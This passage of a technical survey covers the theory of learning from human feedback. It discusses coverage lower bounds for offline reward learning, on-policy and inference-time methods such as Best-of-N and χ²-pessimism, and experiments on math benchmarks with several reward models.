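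Kim and colleagues contrast this with on-policy DPO, which draws each new batch of replies from the current policy and asks people to compare them. Once a batch is large enough to move the policy closer to $\pi^\star$, the next batch contains more replies that are likely under $\pi^\star$, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. They estimate that reaching a parameter error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons in total, compared with $C/\varepsilon^2$ for a fixed source. With $C=22{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 51,000 instead of 2.2 million, up to constants.

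The logarithmic rate can't hold for arbitrarily small errors, because people's choices are random and even perfectly chosen comparisons leave an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. On-policy sampling removes the factor of $C$ that multiplies this error. Kim and colleagues also propose using experimental design to choose which replies to compare, which removes the dependence on $C$ and needs only two rounds. Both methods require new comparisons after learning has begun, so neither can work from a fixed dataset.

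## Whether any reward-learning method can avoid the barrier

A method that fits a reward model to fixed data and then optimizes a policy takes a dataset $D$ and returns a policy $\hat\pi(D)$. The lower bounds for offline learning hold for every rule that maps a dataset to a policy, including rules that train and compare many reward models, penalize unfamiliar actions, or use no reward model. A method can avoid a lower bound only if the problem satisfies a further assumption or the learner gets more data.

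Generating new replies adds no information about the true reward if a reward model fitted to $D$ scores them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Song and colleagues that DPO needs data covering all policies, while proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a policy on replies the policy has just generated, needs only partial coverage. The survey attributes the difference to exploration, since PPO can generate good replies that the dataset lacks. But if the reward model is wrong about a reply nobody rated, generating that reply more often does not correct the error. The same holds for an AI judge trained only on $D$.

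### One argument for every kind of feedback

Suppose a judge sees some items for each record, such as replies or courses of treatment, and the judge's response depends only on the true rewards of those items. If two reward functions agree on every item the data could contain, the judge responds in the same way under both, so the datasets have the same distribution. This holds whether the judge rates one item, picks the better of two, ranks ten or writes a paragraph about them. If no policy does well under both functions, as in the untried-arm example, every learner has high regret under one of them, however large the dataset. For comparisons and rankings, the two functions need to agree only up to a constant for each prompt, so this feedback rules out even fewer reward functions.

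The argument also works for an item that is merely rare. Suppose the two functions disagree only about item C, each record shows $k$ independently drawn items, and each of them is C with probability $q$. Datasets of $n$ records without C have the same probability under both functions, so the total variation distance is at most the chance that C appears. If the two regrets always add up to at least $\Delta$, the worst-case regret is at least

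$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\,(1-q)^{kn}.$$

In the untried-arm example, $\Delta=1/2$. The table shows the bound for 100,000 records when C makes up one item in a million.

| What each record contains | Items shown in total | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| One rating | 100,000 | 0.226 |
| A comparison of two items | 200,000 | 0.205 |
| A ranking of ten items | 1,000,000 | 0.092 |

The form of the feedback affects this bound only through the number of items the judges see.

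### Where the argument could fail

The argument assumes that the choice of items does not depend on the true reward. Demonstrations violate this, because people who know what works tend to do it. Suppose doctors give the best treatment to at least 5% of patients, whichever treatment that is. If drug C were the best, 100 records would omit it with probability at most $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, so its absence is strong evidence that it is not the best. But the 5% assumption also implies $C^\star\le20$. The demonstrations help because they cover the best policy, and the lower bounds assume this coverage is missing. If the doctors have never heard of drug C, their records look the same whether or not it works, and the argument applies again.

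A judge may also comment on items missing from the record. A doctor might write that drug C would have worked better, or that nobody should combine two particular drugs. The first comment acts as a record of drug C, and the second restricts the possible reward functions. In both cases, someone must already know the answer, and the learner must correctly apply a general rule to cases the judge did not consider.

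The remaining way to avoid the barrier is to assume that one of the two reward functions cannot occur. This assumption can let a learner predict rewards for untried actions, but it may not be testable from the data.

### Preferences that no reward function describes

Majorities can prefer reply A to B, B to C, and C to A, even if every individual's preferences are consistent. No reward function can represent such a cycle, which raises the question of whether a method without rewards can avoid the barrier. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) replace the reward function with a preference model, which predicts how often people prefer one reply to another. The model's root mean squared error is $\varepsilon$ on pairs of replies drawn from the base policy.

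The learner looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If the three replies beat each other by equal margins, choosing each with probability 1/3 is such a policy. Hosseini and colleagues measure failure by the duality gap, which here equals $2w-1$, where $w$ is the win rate of the strongest opponent. The gap is 0 if no opponent wins more than half the time and 1 if some reply always wins.

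Their method draws a sample of replies from the base policy and solves the game among them. With enough replies, the gap is at most $3\varepsilon C_{\text{uni}}$, where $C_{\text{uni}}$ is one over the base probability of the rarest possible reply. All replies have to be covered because the opponent may use any of them. They also construct problems in which every method has a gap of at least order $\varepsilon C_{\text{uni}}$. Giving up the reward function therefore makes the requirement stricter. With a reward model, the error in a policy's return grew with the square root of the coverage coefficient, but both replies in a comparison may be rare, so two square roots multiply. If the rarest reply has probability 0.001, the guarantee is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/3,000.

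### Which lower bounds survive known transitions

The transitions in text generation are deterministic and known, so a lower bound that requires the learner not to know them does not apply. The table sorts the main results by whether they have this requirement.

| Lower bound | What the learner does not know | Coverage | Function class or type of reward | Regret or data needed | Holds with known transitions? |
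|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untried arm | One arm's reward | $C^\star$ infinite in one problem | Two reward functions | Regret 1/4 with any amount of data | Yes |
| Rare arm (Rashidinejad and colleagues) | One arm's reward | $C^\star$ finite | No restriction | Regret of order $\sqrt{C^\star/N}$ | Yes |
| Combination lock (Xiao and colleagues) | Transitions and the final reward | Logging policy fixed in advance | No restriction | $A^{\min(S-1,H)}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes | Yes, if they become known only after data collection |
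| Wang and colleagues, main construction | Rewards | Best possible feature coverage, but infinite concentrability | Linear, with every policy's Q-function | $(d/2)^H$ records | Yes |
| Foster and colleagues, first theorem | Transitions and one reward | All-policy concentrability at most 16 | Two candidates, with every policy's Q-function | $S^{1/3}$ records | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Where the first actions lead, and some rewards | $C^\star\le2$ | Four candidates, complete | $\frac1\varepsilon\min\{\sqrt S,1/\Delta^2\}$ records | No |
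| Two-day stay (Zhan and colleagues) | Rewards | State-action coefficient 2, trajectory coefficient infinite | Two reward functions | Regret 1 with any amount of data | Yes |
| Ren and Xie, one label per trajectory | Rewards | State-action coefficient at most 2 | Sum over steps | $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories | Yes |
| Ren and Xie, all steps must succeed | Rewards | State-action coefficient at most 2 | Product of step rewards | $2^H$ trajectories | Yes |

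In Foster and colleagues' problem, a learner that knew the transitions would know how often action 2 leads to state X, whose reward the data show. In Liu and colleagues' problem, it would know which first action leads to last state B, where the records show that $z$ gives a reward of 1. Wang and colleagues' two problems, by contrast, have identical deterministic transitions. They differ in the rewards of the special states, which the data never show, and very slightly in the mean rewards of the ordinary states on the last level.

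The constructions with hidden subsets of states therefore don't apply to text generation, but the one with an untried arm still does, because a whole reply can be treated as a single action and nobody has rated most possible replies. With deterministic transitions, realizability would be sufficient if the data covered every policy, but no dataset can do that for replies of even 100 tokens.

The exemption also ends when a language model acts as an agent. If it browses a website or talks with a user over several turns, the next state depends on how the website or user responds. Those transitions are random and unknown to the developer, so the bounds marked "No" could apply again.

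### How much a given reward error must cost

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues ask how well any method can do with a reward model of a given quality. The learner can draw unlimited replies from a base policy and see each one's learned reward and base probability, but it never sees a true reward. The reward model's root mean squared error on the base policy's replies is $\varepsilon$, and $\bar C$ is again the average probability ratio, here between the best policy and the base policy.

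They prove that for any method and any attainable $\bar C\ge16$, there is a problem in which the regret is at least

$$\frac14\sqrt{\bar C}\,\varepsilon .$$

For example, suppose the base policy picks one of 16 replies with equal probability, and the reward model gives each a reward of 0.5. In truth, one reply has a reward of 0.54 and the rest have 0.5. The mean squared error is $0.04^2/16=0.0001$, so the root mean squared error is $\varepsilon=0.01$. The learned rewards do not show which reply is better, so for at least one choice of the better reply, the learner picks it with probability at most 1/16. Its regret is then at least 0.0375, close to $\sqrt{16}\times0.01=0.04$. The learner would need new human ratings of the 16 replies to do better, because drawing more replies and scoring them with the same reward model adds no information about which one is better.

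Best-of-N does worse than this bound requires. For rewards between 0 and 1 and large enough $N$, its regret is at most of order

$$\frac{\bar C\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt N\,\varepsilon .$$

The first term comes from samples that contain no good reply, and the second from replies whose reward the model overestimates. The parameter $N$ controls both how widely the method searches and how far it can move from the base policy. Choosing $N$ to balance the two terms gives a regret of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ for fixed $\bar C$, up to logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of $N$ improves on this in the worst case.

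An alternative called inference-time pessimism uses a χ² penalty of strength $\beta$. It gives each sampled reply the weight $\max\{(\hat r-\lambda)/\beta,\,0\}$, with $\lambda$ set so that the average weight is 1, and accepts replies with probability proportional to their weights. No weight is much above $1/\beta$, however large the number of draws $N$, so $N no longer controls the risk. With $\beta=0.1$, the method needs on the order of ten draws, whereas imitating a KL penalty of the same strength by accepting and rejecting samples takes about 22,000. Choosing $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt{\bar C}$ reduces the regret to order $\sqrt{\bar C}\,\varepsilon$, which matches the lower bound up to a constant.

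For $\bar C=16$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, these formulas give the following values. The last two rows omit constant factors, and the last number of draws also omits logarithms.

| Method | Regret | Replies drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any method | 0.01 | Any number |
| Best-of-N with the best $N$ | 0.19 | 380 |
| Inference-time pessimism | 0.04 | 400 |

The learner has to know $\bar C$ and $\varepsilon$ to choose $\beta$ this way. A poorly chosen $\beta$ may lead to high regret, but for any fixed $\beta$ the guarantee does not get worse as $N$ grows.

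Best-of-N matches the lower bound, up to a logarithmic factor, if the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities is about as small as the average ratio. The largest ratio can be much greater than the average. For example, if the best policy gives a reply with probability 0.1%, and this is 10,000 times the other policy's probability, the reply adds only 10 to the average ratio, but the largest ratio is at least 10,000.

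### Experiments with four reward models

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), the mathematics and chemistry parts of a general knowledge test (MMLU), and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The table shows the gain in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, in percent. Best-of-N picked from 8,192 replies, and the pessimistic method had the same budget. The reward models range from 1.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

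| Task | Method | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | Armo (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Pessimism | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| GSM8K | Best-of-N | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| MMLU | Pessimism | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MMLU | Best-of-N | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MATH | Pessimism | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |
| MATH | Best-of-N | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |

With the weakest reward model, choosing the best of 8,192 replies was worse on GSM8K than taking the first one. Pessimism did better in eight of the twelve cases, and where it did worse the difference was less than one point. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, which is about one point on GSM8K and four to six on the other tasks. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers chose the best $\beta$ for each case but kept $N$ fixed, when a smaller $N$ would have avoided some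 of the damage.

They suspect that the gains are small because answers in these tasks are either right or wrong. If 5% of the base policy's answers are correct, an optimal policy can sample only from those, in their original proportions, making each 20 times as likely. The largest ratio of the optimal policy's probabilities to the base policy's then equals the average ratio, and their theory predicts that tuned Best-of-N is already close to optimal. They expect a larger difference where quality varies more, such as when graders also judge the proof.

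### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that expected reward is the wrong target when people only compare replies. They measure the win rate, the chance that the policy's reply has a higher true reward than one from the base policy, with ties counting half. The reward model's error, $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, is the share of random pairs on which it disagrees with the true order, where a pair tied in only one of the two orders counts half.

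By this measure, Best-of-N with the right $N$ is optimal up to a logarithm. Coverage still limits every method. Let $\mathcal E_M$ be the part of the best policy's probability that exceeds $M$ times the base policy's. Sriraman and Block prove that the worst-case regret in win rate is at least of order

$$\min_M\big\{M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+\mathcal E_M\big\}.$$

A small $M$ leaves good replies out of reach, and a large one leaves room for the model's errors.

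Best-of-N still performs badly when $N$ is too large. In the earlier two-action example, the bad action B makes up 0.1% of the data and has the highest learned reward. The model orders 99.8% of random pairs correctly, but with $N=1{,}000$ Best-of-N wins only 18% of the time against the base policy. Sriraman and Block propose a simple remedy, which is to draw $N$ replies and return a random one from the top $N/M$, where the user chooses $M$. With $N=10{,}000$ and $M=10$, the top 1,000 contain about ten copies of B, so the method picks B 1% of the time and its win rate is just under 50%. Drawing more replies with the same $M$ does not change how often it picks B.

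Changing the target to win rate also has a drawback, because win rate does not measure how much worse a bad reply is. A policy could win 99% of comparisons and give dangerous advice in the other 1%. Sriraman and Block show that a low $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ does not guarantee low regret in expected reward.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) keep expected reward as the target and adjust the amount of pessimism to each prompt. They assume that the share of base replies with a learned reward within $u$ of the maximum is about $u^{1/\kappa}$. About 1% of replies are therefore within 0.1 of the maximum when $\kappa=0.5$, and about 32% are when $\kappa=2$. Their analysis supports optimism when high scores are rare, because pessimism may miss the few outstanding replies, and pessimism when high scores are common. Their method estimates $\kappa$ from the sampled scores, and it outperformed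 fixed rules in their tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

This method can't avoid the lower bound. It uses only learned rewards, so it makes the same choice whether the top-scoring reply is excellent or overrated. Its advantage in practice depends on rare high scores being reliable.

### What each way out costs

If the true reward is linear in known features and the features in the data vary in every direction, least squares can predict the reward even for actions that don't appear in the data. If the learner also knows the transitions, a policy's return depends only on its average features, so the one-step analysis applies. The ten-level construction of Wang and colleagues shows that assuming only linear Q-functions is not enough to avoid the barrier.

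Data may fit the linear assumption perfectly even when the assumption is false. In the earlier example with two drugs, every patient on record received only one of them. Suppose the true benefit is $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2-x_1x_2$, where the last term is there because the drugs interact badly. That term is zero in every record, so no test on this dataset can detect it, but it lowers the benefit of the mix (0.71, 0.71) by 0.5.

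Neural reward models often end in a linear layer, but *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) notes that fitting this layer does not establish that the true reward is linear in the layer's inputs. It also notes that guarantees can be weak even if the base policy gives every reply some probability, because the compared replies may hardly differ in some direction in feature space. If the mean squared difference in that direction is 0.0001, a root mean squared error of 0.02 on the compared pairs allows an error of 2 in the predicted reward difference between replies that differ by one unit in that direction.

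Some methods aim for less than the best possible policy. In one-step problems, a pessimistic learner can nearly match any policy that the data cover well, but it may miss a better action that nobody has tried. A related method is to stay near the base policy. Letting the learner move further from it increases both the possible improvement and the possible error. Suppose one in 1,000 of the base policy's replies is good, and the learner may make no reply more than $M$ times as likely. It can then produce good replies at most $M/1{,}000$ of the time, and the reward model can misjudge its return by up to $\sqrt M\,\varepsilon$.

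| Limit $M$ | Largest share of good replies | Largest error in the predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | $3.2\varepsilon$ |
| 100 | 10% | $10\varepsilon$ |
| 1,000 | 100% | $32\varepsilon$ |

By the lower bound of Huang and colleagues, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 when $\bar C$ is a million requires a mean squared error below 0.00000016. Even if training achieves this, it is hard to check. An error of 1 on one reply in every 6.25 million would be enough to reach that limit, and a test set would need about 19 million rated replies to have a 95% chance of containing at least one such reply.

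A hospital can test an untried drug by giving it to some patients, who then bear the risk. Developers of language models cannot ask for a good reply that nobody has thought of, so they have to wait until the model generates it. The on-policy method of Kim and colleagues needs a first batch of comparisons about as large as the coverage coefficient. They also cite a two-armed example from two 2025 papers, in which any learner that starts from the base policy needs about that many samples, even if it can collect new data. If the base policy produces the best reply with probability 1 in 22,000, there is a 37% chance that the first 22,000 draws will not include it.

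Choosing comparisons carefully reduces the number needed. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds in terms of the information the chosen pairs provide, and reports better sample efficiency than common heuristics. But people still have to judge pairs that bear on the uncertain replies.

### The worst-case objection

An adversary chooses the problems in all these proofs, and a critic may object that real reward models face no adversary. Trained networks often predict well on inputs that differ from their training data, and best-of-N improved accuracy in ten of the twelve cases above, even with 8,192 replies and no tuning.

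The objection is right that a worst-case bound doesn't predict typical regret. Suppose the untried arm gives a reward of 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the learner knows $p$. It should try the arm only if $p$ is above 1/2, and its expected regret is $\min(p,1-p)/2$. If only 5% of untried treatments work, the expected regret is 0.025, a tenth of the worst-case bound. But this lower figure depends on knowing $p$, which can't be learned from the dataset, so someone has to supply it from experience with similar treatments.

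A reward model can also be accurate on typical replies but wrong about most of the replies an optimized policy returns. Suppose it gives its top score to all excellent replies, which make up 1 in 10,000 of the base policy's replies, and to a set of bad replies that make up 1 in 1,000. The model is right about 99.9% of replies, but 91% of those with the top score are bad, so a learner that searches hard enough will return a bad reply about nine times in ten. This can happen even if the problem wasn't designed to defeat the learner, because maximization selects the replies with the highest scores, and most of those scores are errors. The weakest reward model in the GSM8K experiment may have failed for a similar reason, since its average score kept rising with $N$ while accuracy fell.

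A critic who expects trained networks to do better therefore has to say what assumption makes that possible. Rewards might be linear in certain features, errors might be rare among top-scoring replies, or the optimized policy might stay within a known distance of the data. Each assumption narrows the set of possible problems, and researchers can test some of them by rating a sample of the optimized policy's replies. Low error on the original data is not enough, because both reward functions in the untried-arm example fit the data exactly.
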